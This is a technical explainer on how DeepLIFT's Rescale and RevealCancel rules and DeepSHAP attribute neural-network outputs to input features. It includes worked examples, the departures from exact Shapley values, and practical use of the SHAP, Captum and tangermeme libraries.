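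DeepLIFT replaces the tiny nudge with the whole step from the baseline to the explained input. If a unit has activation t on the explained input and t⁰ on the baseline, its difference from baseline is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the units x₁, x₂, … that feed into t, giving each a contribution C(xᵢ → t), so that

Σᵢ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. It is additivity with a single baseline, and it holds for every hidden unit as well as the output.

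A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but it describes a step of finite size. Multipliers also combine across layers as gradients do. If the units xᵢ feed into the units yⱼ, which feed into z, then

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

To see why this chain rule preserves the sum, multiply each m(xᵢ → z) by Δxᵢ and add up the results. Grouping the terms by yⱼ gives

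Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ → z) × [ Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) ] = Σⱼ m(yⱼ → z) × Δyⱼ = Δz

The bracket equals Δyⱼ because the contributions to each yⱼ add up to its difference from baseline. The last step uses the same property one layer up. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the contributions of the input features add up to the output's difference from baseline.

This chain rule doesn't follow from preserving the sum alone, since a rule that gave all of yⱼ's credit to the first unit feeding into it would also preserve the sum. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which presented the first version of DeepLIFT, derives the chain rule from an extra assumption called linear composition. Under this assumption, a unit responsible for 30% of the change in yⱼ inherits 30% of yⱼ's contribution to z. This is a natural way to share credit, but a correct total is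 not evidence that DeepLIFT has divided it correctly, because other rules would give the same total.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The chain rule needs a multiplier for each single step in the network. For a weighted sum, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the Linear rule sets

C(xᵢ → y) = wᵢ Δxᵢ, so m(xᵢ → y) = wᵢ

The bias b is the same in both runs and cancels out, so DeepLIFT gives it no credit. The rule also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image or sequence.

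A nonlinear function with one input, y = f(x), leaves no choice about the total, because x is responsible for all of Δy. The Rescale rule therefore uses the ratio

m(x → y) = Δy / Δx

This handles the saturated network. With a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Both inputs rose by 1, so each gets ½, and together they account for the output of 1. For the threshold unit with a baseline of 0, the multiplier at x = 10.1 is 0.1/10.1, so the contribution is 0.1. The contribution now grows smoothly from zero as x passes 10.

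An inactive ReLU can also carry information, as another small network in the 2016 version shows. When both inputs fall from their reference value of 0 to −1, a ReLU drops from 2 to 0 and the output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients are zero when both inputs are −1, but DeepLIFT attributes one third of the 0.4 drop to the first input and two thirds to the second.

When x is almost equal to its baseline value, Δy/Δx divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can swamp the result. The ratio approaches the derivative as Δx shrinks, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient in that case. The multiplier matters even when Δx is exactly zero. The unit then makes no net contribution, but its inputs may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. A nonzero multiplier gives those inputs equal and opposite credit through the unit, while a multiplier of zero gives them none.

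### A minimum, worked by hand

Rescale goes wrong on a network that returns the smaller of two positive inputs. The network computes

h₁ = i₁ − i₂, h₂ = ReLU(h₁), o = i₁ − h₂

For the explained input (3, 1), h₁ = 2, h₂ = 2 and o = 1. For the baseline (0, 0), all three are zero. By the Linear rule, i₁ contributes +3 to h₁ and i₂ contributes −1. The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is 2/2 = 1, so both contributions pass through unchanged. In the last step, i₁ gets +3 directly and −3 through h₂, for a total of 0, while i₂ gets −(−1) = +1, so Rescale gives all the credit to i₂.

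The exact Shapley values are different. Raising only i₁ gives min(3, 0) = 0, and raising only i₂ gives min(0, 1) = 0. Whichever input is raised second adds 1, so each gets ½ when averaged over the two orders.

Rescale misses this because it uses the total change of 2 at the ReLU without separating the +3 and −1 that make it up. Between 0 and 2, the ReLU is a straight line with slope 1. If it were a straight line everywhere, the network would compute i₁ − (i₁ − i₂) = i₂, and i₂ should get all the credit. But i₂ can lower h₂ only if i₁ has raised it. If i₁ were 0, h₁ would be −1, the ReLU would output 0, and i₂ would have no effect.

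The error also depends on which input is larger. At (1, 3), h₁ is −2, so the ReLU stays at 0, its multiplier is 0, and Rescale gives all the credit to i₁. At (3, 2.9), i₂ gets all of the 2.9, and at (2.9, 3), i₁ does. Rescale therefore still produces a sudden jump in this network, like the one DeepLIFT removed from the threshold unit.

The RevealCancel rule keeps the two directions apart. It adds up the positive contributions to the nonlinearity's input as Δx⁺ and the negative ones as Δx⁻, then measures the effect of each total with and without the other:

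Δy⁺ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) ]

Δy⁻ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) ]

The multipliers are m⁺ = Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for positive contributions and m⁻ = Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for negative ones. The Shapley formulas for two features give Δy⁺ and Δy⁻, where the features are the positive total Δx⁺ and the negative total Δx⁻.

In the minimum network, Δx⁺ = 3 and Δx⁻ = −1. The positive part adds 3 to h₂ if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so the average is Δy⁺ = 2.5. The negative part adds nothing if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so the average is Δy⁻ = −0.5.

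| Contribution | i₁ | i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To h₁ | +3 | −1 |
| To h₂, by Rescale | +3 | −1 |
| To o, by Rescale | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To h₂, by RevealCancel | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| To o, by RevealCancel | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

RevealCancel matches the Shapley values here because each total contains only one input. But inputs that push in the same direction share a multiplier, so their credit is proportional to their size. For the earlier unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros, neither input alone produces any output and together they produce 2, so the Shapley values are 1 and 1. RevealCancel and Rescale both divide the 2 in the ratio 2:3, giving 0.8 and 1.2.

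### When the cruder rule is preferable

Shrikumar and colleagues still recommend Rescale for some layers. A unit with a threshold may receive many small inputs whose sum is too small to activate it. If those inputs are noise, none of them should get credit, and Rescale gives them none because the unit's output is zero on both the explained input and the baseline. RevealCancel computes the effect of the positive inputs without the negative ones. The positive inputs alone could have activated the unit, so RevealCancel may give credit to both groups.

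The two-pixel unit ReLU(2a − 2b − 1), raised earlier as an objection to SHAP, shows how RevealCancel and Rescale differ. RevealCancel gives a and b their exact Shapley values, +½ and −½. Rescale gives both 0, which matches the NeurIPS referee's intuition that pixels should get no credit for a pattern that isn't there. Choosing Rescale to suppress noise therefore means deliberately departing from Shapley values.

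### Finding two motifs in simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on a problem where they knew which parts of the input mattered. Certain proteins regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. The researchers generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, with up to three copies of each. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

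They trained one network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, whether it contained the TAL1 motif and whether it contained both. The network had two convolutional layers, an averaging step and one fully connected layer. They used the average frequency of each letter at every position as the baseline. For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the attributions of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches a high score on the TAL1 task and a low score on the GATA1 task. On the task that required both motifs, it should give matches to either motif a high score, and a higher one when the other motif was also present.

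On the task that required both motifs, gradient × input, integrated gradients (which averages gradients) and DeepLIFT with Rescale throughout all missed some TAL1 motifs. They gave some strong matches a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. Applying RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The result fits the calculation for the minimum network, because a test for both motifs resembles a minimum in being limited by the weaker piece of evidence.

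Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, found all of these motifs but also gave credit to TAL1 on the GATA1 task, where TAL1 was irrelevant. Gradient × input also showed the threshold problem, with scores that jumped once a motif match reached a certain strength and barely distinguished between stronger matches.

The best results came from using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional ones. Using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisier scores. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this is because the convolutional units act as motif detectors, and the input to a detector that does not activate is mostly noise. On handwritten digits, RevealCancel throughout worked better than versions with Rescale in some layers. The best combination therefore depends on the network, and real data usually has no planted motifs that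 a user could use to choose between combinations.

Rescale sometimes succeeds on this kind of task. In a similar but simpler test in 2016, before RevealCancel existed, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT found both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA.

### Rescale as a modified gradient

The resemblance between multipliers and gradients turned out to be exact enough to program. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the ordinary gradient of a network's output S. To compute it, follow every path from a feature to the output, multiply the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along the path, and add up the products. They then replace each slope f′(z) with another quantity, g(z):

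∂ᵍS / ∂xᵢ = Σ over paths ( product of weights × product of g(z) )

Multiplying this modified gradient by the feature, or by its difference from baseline, gives several known methods.

| Method | g(z) at each nonlinearity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | xᵢ |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε rule) | f(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ |

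The proof for Rescale is short. In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight, the same as its gradient. Multipliers and gradients also follow chain rules of the same form. They differ only at the nonlinear steps, where the Rescale multiplier is the ratio in the table.

This makes Rescale easy to add to existing software. Deep-learning libraries already compute gradients automatically, so a programmer can replace the derivative of each activation function and leave the rest of the network unchanged. RevealCancel doesn't fit this scheme well, because it needs separate multipliers for positive and negative contributions, and an ordinary backward pass carries only one number per unit.

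### Two close relatives

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes credit backwards, but it divides up the output itself rather than the output's difference from a baseline. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, each unit passes its credit down in proportion to the weighted activations it received. If a network's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, this gives the same result as gradient × input, so it shares that method's problems with saturation and thresholds. LRP matches Rescale with a baseline of zeros if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function maps 0 to 0. The sigmoid function maps 0 to 0.5, so the ratio f(z)/z, which LRP uses in place of the gradient, becomes very large when z is near 0. It is about 50 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoids.

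Integrated gradients uses a baseline, as DeepLIFT does. It moves the whole input along a straight line from the baseline x⁰ to the explained input x and averages the gradient on the way:

(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰) dα

In the saturated network, each input's gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input gets ½. In the minimum network, i₂ is the smaller input all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so it gets all the credit. Rescale gives the same attributions in both networks.

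DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients often agree because the Rescale multiplier is the average slope of the nonlinear function between its baseline input and its actual input. They can differ when a path through the network passes through several nonlinear functions, because Rescale averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes. Rescale needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for each point sampled on the line from the baseline to the actual input.

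To compare the methods, Ancona and colleagues set random groups of features to zero, varying the group size, and measured the correlation between the sum of each group's attributions and the change in output. They averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs from each data set. Rescale and integrated gradients agreed closely on most tasks, and they concluded that Rescale is a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients. As the minimum network shows, two methods can agree without either being right. On Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, all the gradient-based methods had low accuracy in predicting the signs of attributions.

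The agreement did not hold for an LSTM, a type of network for sequences in which some units multiply the activations of others. The published rules for Rescale cover functions of one input, and Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for everything else. With a product, the resulting attributions may not add up to the change in output. In their example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) at (3, 2) with a baseline of zeros, both factors are 2 and the output is 4, but the attributions are 4 and 4, which add up to 8. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had already avoided this by multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values. Here that average is 1 for both factors, so the attributions become 2 and 2.

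### Which rules survive in software

Most current software supports the Rescale rule but not RevealCancel. The documentation for kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the original code, lists three later implementations: DeepExplainer in the SHAP library, Ancona and colleagues' DeepExplain, and Captum, a library for PyTorch. DeepExplainer and DeepExplain give the same results as DeepLIFT with Rescale for weighted sums, convolutions and one-input nonlinear functions. None of the three supports RevealCancel. For DeepExplainer and DeepExplain, the documentation attributes this to the difficulty of implementing the rule by overriding gradients. The original code offers both rules, and its default setting for genomics is the mixture that worked best on the simulated DNA. The manual page for innsight's *DeepLift* lists both rules as available in that R package too.

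For functions of two inputs, newer software goes beyond the original Rescale rule. Meta's *Source code for captum.attr._core.deep_lift* follows the SHAP library in handling multiplication, division, minimum and maximum by averaging each input's effect over both orders in which the inputs can be changed. For PyTorch's built-in minimum function at (3, 1), this formula gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, the exact Shapley values. If a programmer writes the same function as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and gives 0 and 1. The two programs return the same output for every pair of inputs, but their attributions differ because DeepLIFT's results depend on the steps used to compute the output.

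## How does DeepSHAP approximate SHAP values, and where does it depart from them?

DeepSHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but computes the multiplier for each step of the network from a Shapley value. This approximates SHAP values quickly, with errors that depend on how the steps combine. Versions of DeepSHAP differ mainly in their baseline.

### Shapley values for the parts

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a whole network but easy to compute for a single weighted sum or ReLU. Lundberg and Lee therefore compute Shapley values for each component separately and combine them using DeepLIFT's chain rule.

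Suppose that the features xᵢ feed into hidden units hⱼ = fⱼ(x), and the hidden units feed into an output g(h). In this notation, the construction from the 2017 paper is:

m(hⱼ → g) = φⱼ(g, h) / (hⱼ − E[hⱼ])

m(xᵢ → hⱼ) = φᵢ(fⱼ, x) / (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

m(xᵢ → g) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → hⱼ) × m(hⱼ → g)

φᵢ ≈ m(xᵢ → g) × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

In the first line, φⱼ(g, h) is the Shapley value of hⱼ when g is treated as the whole model and the hidden units as its features. Dividing this value by the unit's difference from its average gives a multiplier. The second line does the same one layer down, the third chains the multipliers together, and the fourth, the only line with an approximation sign, converts the result back into an attribution.

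For most pieces of a network, the Shapley values give the same rules as DeepLIFT: the Linear rule for weighted sums and the Rescale rule for functions with one input. For a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, the 2017 equations therefore amount to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and an average baseline. Chen and colleagues describe the original DeepSHAP this way in their 2022 paper, but they add that the 2017 account is too brief and informal to be sure what the method involved.

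The exception is the maximum, which many image networks use in max-pooling layers to pass on only the largest activation in each small patch. Lundberg and Lee's Max SHAP procedure sorts the M inputs and finds their exact Shapley values in about M² steps instead of M × 2^M. Their story of the three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 shows why sorting helps. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they get $2 each. Only the first man could have earned the last dollar, so he gets $3 in total.

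The SHAP library doesn't use this procedure for max pooling. The README in a copy of SHAP on GitHub lists max among the operations handled with Shapley equations, which is correct for a maximum of two inputs. But the max-pooling rule in *deep_tf.py*, the library's TensorFlow code, compares the largest activation in the explained input with the largest in the baseline and gives the whole difference to the pooling input that holds the larger of the two. With a baseline of zeros, the three men would get $5, $0 and $0. The total is still right, but Lundberg and Lee's participants most often chose a different division.

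### What the two assumptions do

Lundberg and Lee reach a single average baseline in two steps:

E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ] ≈ f( x_S, E[X_{N∖S}] )

The first step assumes that the features are independent. Anyone who wants interventional values can skip it and start from the middle expression.

The second step assumes that the model is linear, so that its average output equals its output for the average input. DeepSHAP also relies on linearity for its chain rule, which would be exact if the model were linear. Later versions of DeepSHAP no longer assume linearity when averaging, but still rely on it for the chain rule.

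The documentation of Captum's *DeepLiftShap*, a PyTorch version of the method, also lists independence and linearity as assumptions, but there "linear" means that the explanation adds up the effects of the features. The network itself can be nonlinear, and so can the pattern of attributions across many inputs.

### One average baseline, or an average over many

A single ReLU shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the explained input is x = 1 and the background set contains two baselines, −2 and 2. Their mean is 0. Relative to that mean baseline, the output rises from ReLU(0) = 0 to ReLU(1) = 1, so x gets an attribution of +1.

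When each baseline is used separately, the output rises from 0 to 1 relative to the baseline −2, so x gets +1. Relative to the baseline 2, the output falls from 2 to 1, so x gets −1. The average attribution is 0, which is the correct SHAP value because the average output over the background set is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the same as the output for the explained input. The mean baseline gave x a nonzero attribution even though these outputs are equal.

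The correction appears in Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, a workshop paper that two of its three authors wrote partly to fix their own earlier method. They prove that interventional Shapley values are averages of single-baseline ones. The proof takes only a few lines. Let v_b(S) = f(x_S, b_{N∖S}) be the value function for one baseline b, and let w(S) be the Shapley weight on coalition S. The interventional value function v(S) is the average of v_b(S) over the background set D, so

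φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

= Σ_S w(S) × (1 / |D|) × Σ_b [ v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S) ]

= (1 / |D|) × Σ_b { Σ_S w(S) × [ v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S) ] }

The expression in curly brackets is the Shapley value of feature i with b as the only baseline. The third line follows from the second by swapping the order of two sums.

The argument works only if v averages over the same baselines for every coalition. The observational value function averages over different inputs depending on which features are known. The proof in the workshop paper starts from the observational definition but switches to the interventional one in its second line, so its result holds only for interventional values.

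The result also concerns exact single-baseline Shapley values, whereas DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's approximations to them. Using many baselines removes the error from averaging the inputs first, but not any error DeepLIFT makes for each baseline.

The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. SHAP's TensorFlow code multiplies each baseline's multiplier by the difference from that same baseline, then takes the mean. Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025), in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, print a formula that multiplies the multiplier by the average difference instead. For the ReLU above, the multipliers ⅓ and 1 average ⅔ and the average difference is 1, so the formula would give ⅔ instead of the correct total of 0. They ran the SHAP library, so the slip shouldn't have affected their results.

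The 2017 equations also don't specify whether E[hⱼ] is a hidden unit's average activation over the data or its activation for the average input. In the ReLU example, the first is 1 and the second is 0. The two would be equal in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one the choice affects the attributions and can break additivity. Using separate baselines avoids this problem because each baseline produces one activation in every unit.

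### The algorithm

In its current form, DeepSHAP works as follows.

1. Choose one output of the network, such as the logit of a class, and a background set D.
2. Run the network on the explained input x and on one baseline b, and store the activation of every unit in both runs.
3. Set the multiplier of the chosen output to 1 and work backwards through the network. At a weighted sum, multiply by the weights. At a nonlinear function with one input, multiply by the change in its output divided by the change in its input. If the input barely changed, use the gradient. Where several paths lead back to the same unit, add up their multipliers.
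4. Multiply each feature's multiplier by xᵢ − bᵢ. This gives the attributions for baseline b.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every baseline in D and average the attributions.
6. Check that they add up to f(x) minus the average output over D.

For operations with two inputs, such as products, step 3 uses the average over both orders instead. SHAP's TensorFlow code breaks softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and handles each in turn. Explaining a probability therefore involves several nonlinear steps that explaining a logit avoids.

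For each baseline, the code runs the network twice, once on the baseline and once on a copy of the input being explained, and then makes one backward pass. Explaining a second output takes another backward pass per baseline. For a 784-pixel image and 100 baselines, explaining one output takes 200 runs and 100 backward passes, which the software can batch. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that DeepSHAP's computation grows in proportion to the size of the network and the number of baselines. Adding features makes the first layer larger but doesn't add runs.

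With a fixed background set, DeepSHAP involves no random sampling, so it gives the same answer every time. Any error therefore repeats on every run, and more computation doesn't reduce it, unlike the sampling error in Kernel SHAP.

### One group, two groups or all of them

Rescale gives the exact Shapley value for a ReLU on its own. But a ReLU in a network receives a weighted sum, and Rescale treats the sum and the ReLU as separate functions, so its attributions can differ from the Shapley values of the combined unit.

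Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper uses groups of inputs to describe the gap between DeepSHAP's rules and exact Shapley values. We divide a unit's inputs into K groups, compute exact Shapley values with the groups as players, and split each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the unit's input sum. Rescale uses a single group, which therefore gets the whole change in output. RevealCancel uses two groups, one for inputs that push the sum up and one for those that push it down. Giving every input its own group would make the unit's Shapley values exact, but the number of coalitions doubles with each added group, so doing this is practical only for units with few inputs.

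The two groups can be split at a value other than zero. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (2, 3), RevealCancel missed the exact values because both inputs have positive contributions and so share a group. If we split them at their mean contribution of 2.5 instead, each input is in its own group and gets its exact value of 1.

Chen and colleagues tested a variant of RevealCancel that, judging by its name, uses this mean as the dividing line. They explained a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), for 100 random inputs against a baseline of zeros, and compared the results with exact Shapley values. The variant was much more accurate than Rescale and somewhat more accurate than the original RevealCancel. The test did not involve chaining attributions across layers.

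Better rules for single units don't remove the error that comes from chaining attributions across layers. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers a design called ShapNets, in which each hidden unit has so few inputs, typically two to four, that its exact Shapley values are practical to compute. The attributions for the whole network are exact if it has one hidden layer but only approximate if it has more, even though the values for every unit are still exact.

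DeepSHAP can depart from exact SHAP values because it calculates each unit's Shapley values from only two activations per input, one from the explained input and one from the baseline. When some features are known and others absent, a hidden unit can take a third value that neither the explained input nor the baseline produces. The Shapley values of the whole network depend on these mixed cases, which DeepSHAP never computes.

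Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) is designed to include them. For each coalition size, it estimates the distribution of every unit's activation over random coalitions and passes these distributions forward through the network. This takes up to M² evaluations for M features. DASP is still an approximation because it treats the inputs of a hidden unit as independent, which they usually aren't.

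### A wrong sign with the right total

An error in chaining can change the sign of an attribution. Take a made-up network with two inputs:

f = 0.9 i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

This example uses the minimum network from the discussion of DeepLIFT, with the weight on the direct path from i₁ reduced from 1 to 0.9. The explained input is (3, 1) and the only baseline is (0, 0). The output is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 for the explained input and 0 for the baseline.

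The exact Shapley values require the outputs for the two mixed inputs. With i₁ alone, f(3, 0) = 2.7 − 3 = −0.3. With i₂ alone, f(0, 1) = 0, because the ReLU receives −1. In DeepSHAP, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. DeepSHAP therefore attributes 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 to i₁ and +1.0 to i₂.

| | i₁ | i₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ added first | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0.7 |
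| i₂ added first | +0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Exact Shapley value | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.7 |
| DeepSHAP with Rescale | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0.7 |

DeepSHAP gives i₁ a negative value when the exact value is positive, and gives i₂ twice its exact value. Both sets of values add up to 0.7, so checking the total would not reveal the errors. The DeepSHAP row matches the first row because the ReLU behaves linearly when i₁ comes first. When i₂ comes first, the ReLU's input reaches the flat part of the function, which Rescale does not account for.

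The negative sign matches the network's slope at (3, 1), where raising i₁ slightly lowers the output by 0.1 per unit. But SHAP compares i₁ with its baseline of 0, and setting i₁ to 0 would lower the output from 0.7 to 0. Someone who read the −0.3 as meaning that i₁ held the output down would expect the output to rise.

RevealCancel gives the exact values here, because each of its two groups contains a single input.

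Adding a second baseline reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Rescale happens to be exact for the baseline (0, 2), where it gives i₁ +1.2 and i₂ −0.5. DeepSHAP's averages over the two baselines are +0.45 for i₁ and +0.25 for i₂, while the exact values are +0.7 and 0. The sign for i₁ is now right, but i₂ gets positive credit when it should get none.

### When the answer is exact, and which guarantees are lost

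DeepSHAP gives exact interventional values if every step in the network is linear. A chain of weighted sums is itself one weighted sum, and DeepSHAP finds each feature's overall weight by multiplying the weights along each path from the feature to the output and adding up the products. This gives the SHAP formula for a linear model. Chen and colleagues prove this in the appendix to their 2022 paper. DeepSHAP is also exact for a network that passes each feature through its own nonlinear functions and then adds up the results, because there are no interactions to divide among the features. The errors come from nonlinear steps that mix features.

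DeepSHAP is exact if every ReLU is active for the explained input, the baselines and every splice of the two, because the network then behaves linearly on all of these inputs. Checking only the explained input and the baselines isn't enough, since the error in the example above came from the splice (0, 1).

In other networks, DeepSHAP keeps only one useful guarantee from the original SHAP theorem, additivity, and only if the software supports every operation. Symmetry can fail, as it does in the original minimum network at (3, 1), where the two inputs are interchangeable in Shapley's sense but Rescale gives the first 0 and the second 1.

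DeepSHAP also lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The two ways of programming a minimum showed this. If we subtract the hand-written minimum from the built-in one, the resulting program always returns 0. At (3, 1), DeepSHAP gives attributions of +0.5 and −0.5, although the Shapley values are both zero because neither input affects the output.

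This means that consistency fails as well. Two programs with the same outputs have the same marginal contributions, so consistency would require them to have the same attributions. Lundberg and Lee gave consistency as a reason for replacing DeepLIFT's rules with Shapley values. Their change makes each piece of the network consistent on its own, but chaining the pieces together does not preserve consistency for the whole network.

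Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the method doesn't guarantee axioms such as implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging models and finding scientific leads, especially when a model is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a directly interpretable model. That seems sensible, though they add that neither option may be feasible when several companies each own part of the system.

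### Chains of different models

Divided ownership is one reason for the third version of DeepSHAP, which Chen and colleagues call Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP. G-DeepSHAP applies the Rescale rule, which isn't limited to the layers of a neural network, to a series of models in which the output of one is an input to the next. Each model can be a linear model, a set of decision trees or a neural network. Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through decision trees because they have no useful gradients.

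Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score that another company computes. The applicant scores 700 and the baseline applicant scores 600. The bank finds that the score contributes +0.2 to its model's output, or 0.002 per point of difference. The credit company attributes 80 of the 100 points to the applicant's record of paying on time, so that record contributes 80 × 0.002 = +0.16 to the bank model's output. The two companies have to use the same baselines and exchange these numbers for each baseline, but neither has to show the other its model. Chen and colleagues tried this on home-equity loan data with three simulated models: a fraud score, a credit score and a bank model that used both.

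Each model in the chain can have a different attribution method, as long as the attributions add up to the change in that model's output. G-DeepSHAP uses exact SHAP values for linear models and trees, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for networks. Additivity then holds at every link for the same reason it holds at every layer of a single network. The last link can also be the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was, and the attributions then show which features contributed to the error.

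G-DeepSHAP makes the same approximation on a larger scale. If the applicant and the baseline have the same credit score, it sets the multiplier for that link to zero. If a good payment record raised the score by 50 points and a high level of debt lowered it by 50, neither feature would receive any attribution through the score. An exact calculation could give both features substantial values, because it would include the cases where only one of them had changed.

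## How is DeepSHAP run in practice, and how can a result be checked?

DeepSHAP takes only a few lines of code to run, because libraries supply the rules for common layers. If a network contains a step that the library has no rule for, the attributions can be wrong and still look plausible.

Three Python libraries offer DeepSHAP. DeepExplainer, part of the SHAP library, works with TensorFlow and PyTorch networks. Captum has two versions for PyTorch, DeepLift for a single baseline and DeepLiftShap for a background set. Tangermeme, a library for models of DNA sequences, adapts Captum's code and adds automatic checks. SHAP 0.52.0 was released in May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*) and Captum 0.9.0 in April 2026 (piwheels, *captum*).

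### A run from start to finish

Suppose a PyTorch network sorts 28-by-28-pixel pictures of digits into ten classes, and we want to explain its outputs for five pictures.

We first switch the network to evaluation mode. Many networks use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. If it stays on, different activations are zeroed for the explained input and the baseline, so part of the difference between their outputs is random. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* warns that the algorithm doesn't work with dropout on. Evaluation mode also matters for batch normalisation. During training, it rescales activations using the average and spread of the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the others in the batch. In evaluation mode, it uses a fixed average and spread from training, which makes it a linear step.

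Next we choose an output to explain, such as the logit for one class. Captum users specify the class. DeepExplainer explains all ten classes unless the user asks for only the highest-scoring ones. It then ranks the classes separately for each picture, so the top-ranked attributions may be for class 3 in one picture and class 8 in another. The user needs the class numbers, which DeepExplainer returns with the attributions, to tell which class each attribution explains.

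We then supply a background set, perhaps 100 random training pictures, compute the attributions and check additivity for each picture and class.

A change in SHAP's output format can break older code. Before version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, DeepExplainer returned a list with one array per class. It now returns a single array with the classes on the last axis. For our five pictures, it used to return ten arrays of size 5 × 1 × 28 × 28 and now returns one array of size 5 × 1 × 28 × 28 × 10. Older code that takes item 3 to get class 3 now gets picture 3's attributions for all ten classes, and Python raises no error because picture 3 exists. SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* moves the class axis back to the front before plotting. For a network with several separate inputs, DeepExplainer still returns a list, but with one item per input.

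### How many baselines are enough?

The rule of thumb in SHAP's documentation is that 100 random baselines give a good estimate of the average output, and 1,000 give a very good one. Using a whole training set is usually too slow.

The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, falls as 1/√N with N baselines, so using ten times as many baselines makes it about three times smaller. The documentation gives 1/√N as the rate for the variance, but the variance falls as 1/N.

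A feature's attribution is also an average over N baselines. If its single-baseline attributions have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√N. Suppose s is 0.2 and the average is +0.01. With 100 baselines the standard error is 0.02, so a different random background set could easily give a negative value. With 1,000 baselines it is about 0.006, which is still more than half the attribution. We can check whether a small value has a stable sign by repeating the run with another random background set.

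In genomics, a common baseline is a shuffled copy of the DNA sequence being explained that keeps the same pairs of neighbouring letters but breaks up the motifs. The tangermeme tutorial compares 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles for a sequence containing two copies of one motif. The attributions for the two copies became more alike as the number of shuffles rose, but each increase made less difference than the last. To compare attributions for two outputs of a network, the tutorial recommends using the same shuffles for both, so that differences between baselines don't affect the comparison.

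Some computing time can be avoided because the explained input's activations are the same for every baseline. In *ONNXExplainer*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) stored the activations that SHAP recomputes and reported speed gains of up to 500% on four image networks.

### What happens to each kind of layer

Captum and tangermeme look up each layer's type in a list of rules for nonlinear steps. If the type isn't listed, they use the layer's ordinary gradient, which amounts to treating the layer as linear.

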